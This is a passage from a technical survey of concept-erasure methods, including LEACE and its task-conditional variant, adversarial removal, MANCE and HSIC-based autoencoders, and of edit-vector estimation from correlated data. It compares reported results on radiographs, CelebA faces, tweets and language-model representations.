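| Tube, conditional, logistic attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

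LEACE passed two common audits. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theory guarantees, and the attack without the diagnosis stayed below the ceiling. But the conditional AUROC was 0.771, so the representations still revealed past treatment among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who relied on the attack without the diagnosis would also prefer LEACE, which scored 0.804 against 0.857 for the other method, although the two methods leak about equally once the diagnosis is known.

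Task-conditional LEACE recovered 76% of the accuracy that the linear probe lost under LEACE. Most of that loss came from distinguishing images with both a tube and a collapsed lung from images with neither. Guardedness requires the average task score to be the same with and without a tube. Collapsed lungs are far more common in images with a tube, so a linear score can meet this requirement by being lower for every image with a tube, which moves the scores of treated collapsed lungs towards those of healthy lungs. If the scores for each combination of tube and diagnosis follow bell curves of equal width, and separate the diagnoses equally well with and without a tube, the separation between "both" and "neither" shrinks by a factor of 1 − β. The AUROC for this comparison fell from about 0.95 to 0.61 under LEACE, but only to 0.89 under the task-conditional version.

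Part of the benefit could come from letting the probe use the tube as a shortcut for the diagnosis. That can't explain all of it, because the probe also did better on images without tubes, where its AUROC was 0.854, against 0.808 after LEACE.

The evidence on leakage is less precise. He and colleagues tested whether task-conditional LEACE raised the conditional AUROC by less than 0.0785, the noise level they measured by shuffling the tube labels. This margin is wide, and they chose it to reflect what the attack can detect, not how much extra leakage is acceptable. Task-conditional LEACE leaked slightly more than LEACE with two other networks, by 0.025 with DINOv2 and 0.023 with BiomedCLIP. Both increases are within the margin, but their confidence intervals exclude zero. The likely weak point is the rarest cell, images that show a tube without a collapsed lung. There are only 170 of them,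 and about 100 were available in each round to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Still, the linear leakage that LEACE leaves is not just sampling error. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same images that they attacked, the logistic attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version.

Another method, proposed earlier for medical representations, increased conditional leakage. Across the three networks, the small-network attacker's conditional AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the raw representations. The method applies the regression correction for probes, with the tube label as the correlate. It subtracts a vector from the representation of every image with a tube, and part of that vector points along the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the shift itself can mark those who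 have a tube.

### How strong the association has to be

One medical dataset gives only one value of β. He and colleagues therefore also chose 100 pairs of CelebA attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the factor to hide. In 85 pairs every cell had enough images. They ran each pair with four image networks and measured the linear probe's loss on comparisons between faces with and without the hidden attribute, which is where the theory places the cost:

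| Association | Pairs | Average size of β | Loss under task-conditional LEACE minus loss under LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 29 | 0.013 | +0.0003 to +0.0009 |
| Middle | 28 | 0.063 | About 0 |
| Strong | 28 | 0.226 | −0.020 to −0.022 |

The new method removed about two thirds of the loss in the strongly associated pairs. It did slightly worse than LEACE in the weakly associated pairs, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one and these pairs have almost no association to preserve.

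Before the main experiment, the researchers hypothesized that task-conditional LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all pairs. The hypothesis failed because correcting for the study's 12 tests raised the p-values for the four networks from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109, above the 0.05 threshold. The result for strong associations agrees with the theory and with the larger effect in the radiographs, but it comes from a descriptive breakdown, not a hypothesis test. Leakage did not increase under task-conditional LEACE, and the conditional AUROC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than under LEACE.

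The size of the loss was easier to predict. The bell-curve formula, which uses only measurements made before erasure, explained 92–96% of the variation in the loss caused by LEACE across the pairs. For the radiographs, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. Someone planning a release can therefore estimate the loss for users of linear models before applying LEACE.

Neither method protected much against non-linear attackers on CelebA. After LEACE, their conditional AUROC was still between 0.860 and 0.900, so they kept 92–97% of their original advantage over chance.

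### Conditional leakage in other data

Linear probes alone can find a good deal of conditional leakage. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, trained a separate probe for the unwanted factor within each task label. They rescaled its balanced accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Data | Task | Factor removed | Before | LEACE | SPLINCE |
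|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | Land or water bird | Background | 85.7 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 98.6 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Tweets | Mentions another user | Dialect | 61.8 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | Mentions gender or sexual orientation | 51.9 | 33.4 | 33.3 |

A probe trained on all the data without regard to the task scored below 10 after either method. The factor and the task label matched in 88–95% of training examples, so the covariance equation predicts strong conditional leakage. The logistic attacker in the radiograph study detected less leakage, perhaps partly because it had to use one direction for both diagnoses and so would miss a signal that reverses between them.

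Pont and Garth also trained a small network to rearrange the representation before erasure, so that removing the factor would harm task performance less. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing cell by 22 percentage points, averaged over several erasers and all four datasets. Combined with LEACE, the network reduced conditional leakage from 33.4 to 10.2 for the comments, but left it at 95.8 for the biographies. It often didn't reduce what a non-linear probe could recover.

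The choice of target also matters for methods that match whole distributions rather than only averages. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained invertible networks to give demographic groups the same distribution of representations, either overall or within each task label. They used five tabular datasets and two radiograph tasks, after deleting half of the positive examples from one group (women in the radiograph tasks, and the group with fewer positive examples in the tabular datasets). On the Dutch tabular dataset, matching the overall distributions reduced the task AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71, while the AUROC for predicting the group within a label rose from 0.77 to 0.79. Matching within labels kept the task AUROC at 0.89 and reduced the group AUROC to 0.56. Two other tabular datasets showed the same pattern. The choice made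 little difference on the radiographs, where both targets greatly reduced what probes could recover about the group and lowered the task AUROC by only 0.01.

Matching within labels is also more robust when the population changes. If a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same in those who have it, the distributions within each label stay matched, but the overall distributions no longer match because they contain different shares of sick and healthy people. When Parikh and colleagues changed the base rates after training, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19 for the networks matched overall. For those matched within labels, the gap in error rates went from 0.05 to 0.03.

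Conditional removal also has drawbacks. Suppose that, among patients with the disease, one group tends to have more severe cases. Matching the groups within that label then requires giving patients of different severity the same representation, which hides a real clinical difference. Parikh and colleagues also show that full independence within labels generally conflicts with calibration by group, under which a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a 30% rate of disease in every group.

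### Refitting the eraser during training

An eraser fitted after training has to work with whatever the encoder has learned. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) instead apply the eraser while training a network that compresses images for transmission over a noisy channel. They fit a separate LEACE projection within each task label and refit all of them every five passes through the training data. Without refitting, the encoder could move the unwanted factor into directions that the projections don't cover. The receiver must predict the label to choose the matching projection, a step that the single map avoids.

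On CelebA, with smiling as the task and "Male" as the factor to hide, the network kept a task accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 60.7% when the projections were fitted once after training. Such a large loss is not typical of conditional erasure, since the single map in the radiograph study was also fitted after training and reduced task performance far less.

There is less evidence that refitting improves privacy. A non-linear attacker identified the hidden factor with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% possible from the smile label alone. But this attacker didn't have the smile label, so the comparison has the same limitation as the imputation ceiling. The attacker's accuracy was also below 58.0%, at 56.9%, on an encoder with no privacy measures. When Eid and colleagues switched off all the privacy terms in their system, the attacker's accuracy was 55.3%, the same as with all of them on.

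### When to block the permitted inference too

Removal across the whole dataset is the right target when nobody should be able to infer Z, even through W. A hospital might want this because it is sharing representations for a purpose that doesn't involve the diagnosis, or because it considers treatment history too sensitive for anyone to guess accurately. If the representation is fully independent of Z, an attacker who sees nothing else can only guess from how common Z is. The same target is suitable when the aim is to correct outcomes deliberately. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) points out that even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when the label and the group are associated, so parity makes sense mainly for someone who wants predictions to differ from the recorded labels, as in affirmative action.

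In these cases, the accuracy lost to LEACE does bring some protection, but only against linear models. In the radiograph study, a linear probe's score for a collapsed lung also predicted whether an image had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.909 on the raw representations. LEACE reduced this to 0.569, and task-conditional LEACE only to 0.835. But when a small network was trained to detect collapsed lungs after LEACE, its score predicted tubes with an AUROC of 0.880, almost at the imputation ceiling. Blocking that inference as well would require either a non-linear eraser, with the loss of accuracy that full independence requires, or restrictions on who receives the data.

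## Does adversarial training remove a factor or only hide it?

Many researchers try to hide a factor from both linear and non-linear models by training the encoder against a second network, the adversary, which predicts the factor from the representation. Even when the adversary does no better than guessing, a new network trained on the same representation can often still predict the factor.

### How gradient reversal works

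Let W again be the task label and Z the factor to hide. The encoder turns an input into a representation h, a classifier predicts W from h, and the adversary predicts Z from h. Call their errors L_W and L_Z. Training adjusts the two sides towards different goals:

Adversary: minimise L_Z

Encoder and classifier: minimise L_W − λL_Z

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the adversary does worse. The weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the task loss.

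In 2015, Ganin and Lempitsky introduced a simple way to train the encoder and the adversary at the same time, by placing a gradient-reversal layer between them. The layer passes h to the adversary unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. The gradient reaches the adversary's own weights before it is reversed, so they still move towards a lower L_Z, while the reversed gradient pushes the encoder's weights towards a higher L_Z.

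Suppose raising one encoder weight by a small amount ε lowers L_W by 0.3ε and L_Z by 0.5ε, so that it helps with the task but also reveals the factor. The encoder's objective then changes by (0.5λ − 0.3)ε. If λ is 0.5, the change is −0.05ε and training raises the weight. If λ is 1, the change is +0.2ε and training lowers the weight, which reduces task accuracy somewhat. When W and Z are associated, many weights are likely to both help with the task and reveal the factor, so the choice of λ matters more.

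### Why an adversary can fail while the factor remains

Adversarial training removes Z only if the adversary is always the best possible predictor of Z from the current representation. An adversary can fall short of this because it is too simple. Suppose h is a single number that is 0 for inputs without Z and either −1 or +1, equally often, for inputs with Z. The average of h is 0 in both classes, so a logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess, but a network that computes h² identifies Z perfectly.

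Another problem is that the encoder changes at every step, so the adversary has to keep adapting. Suppose h is +1 with Z and −1 without, and the adversary has learned this rule. If the encoder then swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong on every input, although h still reveals Z completely. The encoder's objective rewards this swap more than deleting Z, at least until the adversary adapts, because the swap raises the adversary's cross-entropy more. When Z is present in half of the inputs, an adversary that always predicts a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while one that gives the right answer a probability of only 10% has a cross-entropy of 2.30.

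A fairer test is to freeze the encoder after training and fit a new classifier, the attacker, from scratch.

### Recovering race, gender and age from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word and was a standard text encoder at the time. The researchers deleted emojis and user mentions from the tweets. The two tasks were to predict whether the deleted emojis were happy or sad and whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The factors to hide were the tweet author's race, gender and age. The race labels were predicted from the author's location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect.

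The datasets had about 160,000 training tweets each, with all four combinations of task label and hidden factor equally common. A constant guess would therefore be right 50% of the time:

| Task and hidden factor | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
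| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The adversaries themselves ended within four points of 50%. Adversarial training did remove some information about race, but it barely affected gender and age.

The attacker had the same architecture, training tweets and test tweets as the adversary, so extra capacity or data can't explain why it did better. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap either. If the encoder had hidden the factors only on its own training tweets, attackers should have failed on those tweets, but they reached 58.1% to 64.3%. An important remaining difference is that the attacker learned from a fixed encoder.

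Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words were partly responsible for the leakage, because they appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide the information they carry. They repeated the race and sentiment experiment ten times and found that the tweets attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words. But when they combined parts of a protected and an unprotected encoder, most of the leakage came from the recurrent part, not the word vectors. The attacker's accuracy was 67.8% with an unprotected recurrent part and protected word vectors, and 59.3% with the reverse combination.

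Making the adversary wider helped with gender and age but not with race. Raising λ helped in some cases, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%. Training against five adversaries, each with a different random start, reduced the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8% and of gender from 58.5% to 54.1%. With ten adversaries, the network could no longer learn the task.

### When race and sentiment are associated

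Elazar and Goldberg then built a training set in which one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, so β was 0.6. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, so scores above 50% indicate the conditional leakage described earlier.

Without an adversary, the attacker identified race 73.5% of the time, up from 64.5% on the balanced training set. One adversary reduced this to 60.6%. Wider adversaries were less effective (63.8% to 69.4%), as were two adversaries (70.8%). Five adversaries reduced it the most, to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

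The training objective causes part of the difficulty. On 80/20 data, an adversary can beat a constant guess using sentiment alone, so the penalty penalizes the encoder for representing sentiment at all. Funke and colleagues' conditional penalty avoids this by comparing only examples that share a label.

### Does the recovered signal carry over to new data?

In 2019, Barrett and colleagues, including Elazar, revisited the experiments. They found that the attackers generalised poorly to new samples from the same domain and to other domains, and concluded that the attackers relied on correlations specific to the original sample. Such correlations would not bias the model's decisions on new inputs.

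This fits poorly with a check in the original paper, where recovery of race rose to 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the check used the sentiment task while the reply focused on mentions.

How much harm a leftover signal does depends on why the factor is being removed. If the aim is to stop decisions from depending on race, a signal that disappears on new inputs does little harm. If the aim is privacy, even a signal specific to one released dataset is a leak, because an attacker may have labels for some of the people in it and use them to identify the rest.

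### The linear version of the game

In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed R-LACE, which restricts both sides to linear operations. One side chooses an orthogonal projection P that deletes k directions, and the other chooses a linear classifier w that predicts Z from what remains:

max over P, min over w: average error of w on Ph

Unlike INLP, R-LACE chooses the projection that makes the best classifier fitted afterwards perform as badly as possible. Projections that delete exactly k directions are hard to search over because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore includes these averages in its search and converts the result into a projection at the end.

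For a factor with two values, the solution follows directly from the guardedness theorem. If P deletes one direction, that direction must be c, the difference between the class means, so the result is the orthogonal projection compared with LEACE earlier. Researchers can therefore check the end point of the linear game by subtracting one class mean from the other, though this projection has the same drawbacks and limits as other linear erasers.

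### Editing along the natural representations

Games between non-linear networks have no such formula. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) keep the non-linear probe but use it to edit finished representations instead of to train the encoder. They assume that representations of real inputs occupy a thin, curved part of the space, called a manifold, and that an edit does less damage to other factors if the edited representation stays there.

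In each round, the method finds the direction in which a neural probe's prediction of Z changes fastest for a given input. It then finds the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these main directions, giving more weight to those with greater variation. Finally, it moves the input along the resulting direction by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. The method runs for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eight.

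The full version, MANCE++, begins by applying LEACE and then deleting the two directions in which the classes' spreads differ most. These steps would handle the example of 0 and ±1, where the classes have the same average but different spreads.

Avitan and colleagues erased sycophancy, gender and safety from 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each of these factors they chose another to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. They capped the accuracy that the preserved factor could lose and reported the strongest erasure within the cap. The entries below give the attacker's average accuracy above the majority baseline, in percentage points, followed by the number of the 39 settings in which the method stayed within the cap:

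| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| Obliviator, a non-linear eraser from 2025 | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ with unrestricted edits | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.9% of the time. The attacker's average accuracy at predicting gender was 74.3% after LEACE and 53.9% after MANCE++. MANCE++ lowered profession accuracy by an average of 1.4 points.

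Correlation still limited the method. In a further test on CelebA photographs represented by CLIP, Avitan and colleagues erased each of the 40 attributes in turn. MANCE++ stayed within a one-point loss for 39 attributes when the factors to preserve were the five least correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 when they were the five most correlated. For "Male", the five most correlated attributes include lipstick and heavy makeup.

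The evidence for complete erasure is weaker than the zeros in the table suggest. The attacker was a single kind of network with 128 hidden units, trained for 200 steps, while the probe inside the eraser had 512 units and trained for 800. This attacker can miss information. After LEACE alone, it predicted gender in Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, no better than the 53.9% baseline, but it scored 60.6% after two more directions were deleted. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, so that information was already there after LEACE.

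Avitan and colleagues also used the test data to choose the round with the strongest erasure, which favours methods with many rounds to choose from. The comparison with unrestricted edits drops both the manifold and the separate limit on each input's movement, so it does not isolate the effect of either. The paper's counts for Obliviator are also inconsistent, since one table has it within the one-point cap in all 39 settings and another in only 13.

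### Replacing the adversary with a penalty

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, avoid the game altogether. They train an autoencoder whose encoder turns the original representation h into a new one, r. The decoder rebuilds h from r and the true value of Z. Training minimises

‖h − d(r, Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(r, Z)

Here d is the decoder, and HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) is a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only when r and Z are independent. The decoder receives Z separately, so r only has to contain the rest of the information that the decoder uses to rebuild h.

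A short calculation shows why this is a sensible target. Since r is computed from h alone, knowing Z as well as h says nothing more about r. If r is also independent of Z, the information that r carries about h is

I(h; r) = H(h | Z) − H(h | r, Z)

The first term is the uncertainty about h that remains once Z is known, and it does not depend on r. The second is the uncertainty about h that remains once both Z and r are known. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so r keeps as much information about h as any representation independent of Z can.

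The theorem describes a perfect solution, which training on a finite sample may not reach. Simai and colleagues also assume that the rest of the content is independent of Z, which is false when factors are correlated. They tested this assumption in a simulation with three hidden quantities, making one increasingly dependent on Z. The attacker stayed at chance throughout, and the other two quantities remained almost perfectly readable. The quantity tied to Z gradually became harder to read, as it must if Z is to stay hidden.

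On biographies, the researchers removed gender without using the profession labels. A constant guess gets gender right 53.7% of the time, and the most common profession accounts for about 30% of the biographies:

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator at similar leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
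| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The method keeps much more of the task information than Obliviator does. But gender accuracy was two to four points above the baseline in three models and more than nine points above it in Llama.

The attacker was stronger than the one in the MANCE experiments. It had five hidden layers, and Simai and colleagues trained it three times on each representation and counted its best result. They also ran further probes and a statistical test for remaining dependence. But they trained each eraser five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so the results look somewhat better than a typical run's.

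Another of their experiments shows how much information a trained attacker can miss. They edited the representations of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, to make toxic prompts look non-toxic. New probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before editing and 71.3% after an affine edit that matches the means and covariances of the two classes. When the researchers mathematically reversed the edit and retrained the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Reversing an invertible map adds no information, so the edit had only made toxicity harder for the probes to learn. Their own autoencoder compresses the representation and can't be reversed this way. It left toxicity detectable with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% from the prompt's topic alone.

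### A silent output and a changing encoder

Nobody knows exactly how a real language model stores a factor. Samanta and colleagues did know how their small autoencoder stored its features, because they could trace each one's contribution. They trained it to stop outputting one feature, B, while still outputting the others. This isn't adversarial training, but it raises the same question of whether training removed B or only hid it.

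When the encoder stayed fixed, restoring one saved number in the output layer recovered much, but not all, of the model's ability to detect B. Across 100 such models, the average AUROC for B rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs with B.

A larger output alone would not have proved recovery. Replacing the output step with one that returns the absolute value of its input raised the output for B sharply, but raised it more for inputs that contained A without B, so the AUROC fell to 0.159, well below chance. In another version of the network, with a smoother output step, suppression cut the typical size of the output from 0.136 to 0.007. These outputs still separated inputs with B from those without it almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.851.

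The outcome changed when the encoder was trained too. With the encoder learning at the same rate as the output layer, the length of B's contribution to the representation shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the saved number no longer helped, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible attacker, built from decision trees, still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced this to 0.502, because B's remaining contribution was so small that noise too weak to have much effect on a normal signal obscured it.

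Surprisingly, the penalty on B was not needed for this shrinkage. When Samanta and colleagues removed B's output from the objective and trained only the other 15, B's contribution shrank to 0.0025. When they also set B to zero in every input, it kept its original length. Their explanation is that B interferes with the other outputs. If v is the vector that B adds to the representation, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond, then under simplified conditions their error is

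L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

The last term is never negative, so training shrinks v in every direction that affects the other outputs. This argument requires B to be independent of the other features. If B were correlated with A, its contribution could help the network predict A, and the same training might preserve it. The experiments don't cover that case.

### What a convincing test needs

An attacker that beats the baseline proves that information about the factor remains, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the information is gone, because another attacker might still find it. The attackers should therefore be new networks trained after the encoder and eraser are final, with several restarts and at least as much capacity as the adversary or probe used for removal. They should also include different kinds of model, since decision trees found information that linear probes had missed.

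The attackers need testing as well. A useful control is to scramble the original representations with an invertible map and check that the attackers recover the factor as accurately as before. The reversed edit in the toxicity experiment suggests that some attackers would fail this test. Without this control, a score at the baseline may only mean that the attacker didn't train properly.

If the factor and the task are associated, the attacker's data should be balanced within each task label, as in the 80/20 tweet experiment, or the report should give conditional scores. Decisions such as when to stop erasing should be based on validation data, and the final test should use inputs that the eraser has never seen. The test set must also be large enough to support the claim. For accuracies near 50%, the standard error is about 50/√n percentage points, or 1.0 for 2,400 examples and 2.9 for 300.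 The MANCE experiments used test sets of these sizes but counted an attacker as at chance if it came within 0.5 points of the baseline, a margin smaller than either standard error.

Low leakage means little unless the test also reports accuracy on the task and on the factors most correlated with the hidden one, because an eraser can prevent all leakage by outputting the same vector for every input, which removes all information. The test should also state what an attacker is assumed to have, such as the task label, the formula of the edit, an earlier copy of the weights or the ability to retrain the encoder. A company that keeps its model private and filters only its outputs can rule out some of these, but a hospital that shares representations also has to consider attacks developed later, because it can't take the representations back.

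## How can an edit vector for one factor be extracted from correlated data?

Changing a factor, rather than removing it, requires an edit vector. Under the additive model, the edit vector for A should equal δ_A. Researchers usually estimate it with a difference of means or with matched pairs, but some train a linear classifier for A and use the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary.

A difference of means from correlated data gives δ_A + βδ_B. White removed the second term from his smile vector by balancing the cells. He used the same method to separate smiling from an open mouth, where β is 0.52 and the association comes from how people smile rather than from the choice of photographs. Balancing gave him a vector for each factor, and he could apply each to a face in a different amount. He showed example images but did not measure how much the second factor changed.

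### Projecting one classifier normal out of another

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) corrected the edit vectors instead of the data. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a random code into an image and is trained against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. They generated 500,000 faces from codes of 512 numbers with PGGAN, an early high-resolution generator, and scored each face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses with a network trained on the CelebA face dataset. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70% of them to separate the two groups by the widest margin. The edit vector was the normal to the SVM's boundary, scaled to length 1.

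Moving a code along the age vector made the face older and also more male. Adding glasses made it older. The correlations among these attributes were nearly the same in the generated faces as in the real photographs, and the cosines between the normals followed a similar pattern. To age a face without changing its gender, Shen and colleagues subtracted the component of the age normal n₁ along the gender normal n₂:

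n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

In the example images, the new vector aged faces with little change in gender. A glasses vector with the age and gender directions projected out mainly added glasses.

This works if the score for gender is proportional to n₂·z, where z is the code. Moving the code by d then changes the score in proportion to n₂·d, which is zero for the projected vector. n₂ therefore has to be an accurate probe for gender, but it doesn't have to change gender when added to a code. PGGAN's codes come from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction and no correlations, so the correlation between two such scores equals the cosine of the angle between their normal vectors. In most representations, the correlation and the cosine can differ.

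StyleGAN, a later generator, converts the random code into a second code before drawing the image. The normals in this second space were almost perpendicular, so projection barely changed them, but ageing a face still added glasses. Shen and colleagues suggest that the second codes have a more complicated distribution and that linear boundaries may describe them poorly. Even in PGGAN, the side effects depended on which attribute was edited, which a cosine can't capture because it is the same in either order. Adding glasses raised the age score a lot, whereas ageing a face barely changed the score for glasses.

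Later work on GANs returned to balancing. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) fits the classifiers on equal numbers of generated faces for each of the 2ᵐ combinations of m attributes. Getting one more face with a rare combination may require generating a very large number of faces, so the paper also considers replicating rare examples. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) uses edits to create images with the rare combinations. It generates pairs of images with the same predicted target label and opposite values of a predicted protected attribute, such as glasses.

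### Orthogonalising compared with solving for both factors

Projection behaves differently when both vectors are differences of means from correlated data. In the 80/20 example, the plain vectors are v_A = (2, 1.8) and v_B = (1.2, 3). Orthogonalising v_A against v_B gives

(2, 1.8) − 0.747 × (1.2, 3) = (1.10, −0.44)

The orthogonalised vector contains only 55% of δ_A. If we scale it up until it switches A fully on, it becomes (2, −0.8) and removes 27% of B, whereas the plain vector added 60%. Orthogonalising overcorrects because v_B contains 0.6δ_A, so a vector that adds δ_A and is at right angles to v_B must also subtract some of δ_B.

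If the true directions are perpendicular and each factor is present in half of the inputs, the orthogonalised vector is proportional to

δ_A − β(‖δ_A‖² / ‖δ_B‖²)δ_B

The size of the error therefore depends on the lengths of δ_A and δ_B. If they were equally long, orthogonalising would turn a 60% gain in B into a 60% loss. If δ_A were longer, orthogonalising would make the vector worse.

Solving for both shifts together avoids this error. The plain vectors give two equations, v_A = δ_A + βδ_B and v_B = βδ_A + δ_B, and the solution for δ_A is

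δ_A = (v_A − βv_B) / (1 − β²)

In this example, the formula gives (1.28, 0)/0.64 = (2, 0), the true shift. A linear regression that predicts the representation from both labels gives the same answer. If A and B have different overall shares, the β for B given A differs from the β for A given B. The numerator then uses the β for B given A, and the denominator uses the product of the two βs instead of β².

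Like any joint estimate, this one becomes noisy when β is close to 1. At β = 0.98, the plain vectors are (2, 2.94) and (1.96, 3), which are nearly identical, and the formula divides their small difference by 0.0396. An error of 0.01 in the first coordinate of v_A alone would grow to 0.25. The same inputs produce both vectors, so their errors partly cancel, but the standard error is still five times what it would be with independent factors. Orthogonalising doesn't avoid this problem, because it leaves only 3% of δ_A at β = 0.98, and scaling the result back up magnifies the noise.

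Overlap between the true directions causes a separate error. Suppose again that δ_B is (3, 3). Orthogonalising the true δ_A against it gives (1, −1), the probe direction from the earlier example, which takes away a third of B when used as an edit. The original vector was correct, and the repair spoiled it. The table compares the methods on the 80/20 data or, where stated, on balanced data:

| Edit vector for A | Change in B, perpendicular shifts | Change in B, overlapping shifts |
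|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | +60% | +60% |
| Difference of means, orthogonalised against v_B | −27% | −39% |
| Normal of the widest-margin classifier | 0 | −33% |
| Difference of means, balanced data | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced, then orthogonalised | 0 | −33% |
| Joint solution | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the share of δ_B that the edit adds or removes when it is just strong enough to switch A on. The difference of means is wrong because A and B are associated in the data. The error in the classifier normal here comes from overlap between A and B in the representation, which balancing the data does not change. With real data, where the evidence for A varies in strength, the classifier may also give weight to a factor correlated with A, as the margin theorem of Kumar and colleagues shows.

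Balancing or the joint solution is right when both factors have labels, the rare cells have enough examples and the contributions add. Projection is right when the vector projected out is a probe for B that A does not affect. In both columns, that probe is (0, 1). Removing the component of v_A along it gives (2, 0) when the shifts are perpendicular and (3.8, 0) when they overlap. Both results point along δ_A, but the second is 1.9 times as long as δ_A. In more than two dimensions, the result can also keep traces of B that the probe doesn't measure.

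### Right angles depend on the coordinates

Rescaling a coordinate can alter the result of orthogonalising. Suppose we halve the second coordinate of every representation and double the next layer's weights on it, so that the network's outputs stay the same. The joint solution still switches on A alone, but the orthogonalised vector from the 80/20 data with perpendicular shifts now removes 107% of B instead of 27%.

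*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes edit vectors from probes. If an invertible matrix M changes the representation from h to Mh, an edit vector v becomes Mv. A probe w has to become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give every input the same score as before. The effect of the edit on the probe's score, w·v, then stays the same, but the dot product and cosine of two edit vectors generally change. Measuring an angle between edit vectors therefore requires choosing an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, while computing an edit vector as a difference of means does not.

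The choice matters more at some places in a network than at others. A transformer's attention takes the dot product of two vectors, the query and the key, so any invertible change to the queries can be offset by a change to the keys without affecting the output. Some models also encode word positions at this step, which restricts the possible changes. Yao and colleagues conclude that ordinary angles between query directions are not properties of the model's function. These changes don't affect the main stream of representations between layers, so they are no reason to distrust angles there.

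Park and colleagues proposed an inner product for the last step of a language model, where the probability of the next word y depends on the dot product of a context vector λ and a word vector γ(y). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why these probabilities don't determine the vectors' coordinates. We can replace γ(y) with M(γ(y) − γ₀) and λ with (M⁻¹)ᵀλ, where M is any invertible matrix and γ₀ is any fixed vector. This subtracts λ·γ₀ from the dot product for every word. The softmax, which turns the dot products into probabilities, cancels this shared change, so the model's outputs stay the same.

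Park and colleagues choose M so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, are at right angles. They call the result the causal inner product. A valid edit to one of these concepts must leave the probabilities for the others unchanged. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this inner product as giving probing and steering a common geometry.

Park and colleagues estimate it by whitening the word vectors over the whole vocabulary, which assumes that the concepts are statistically independent in a randomly chosen word. This assumption matters in the four-cell example. Whitening the balanced data makes δ_A and δ_B perpendicular, even when δ_B is (3, 3). Whitening the 80/20 data builds the association between the factors into the geometry, so the true shifts have a cosine of −0.6 and the plain vectors a cosine of 0.6.

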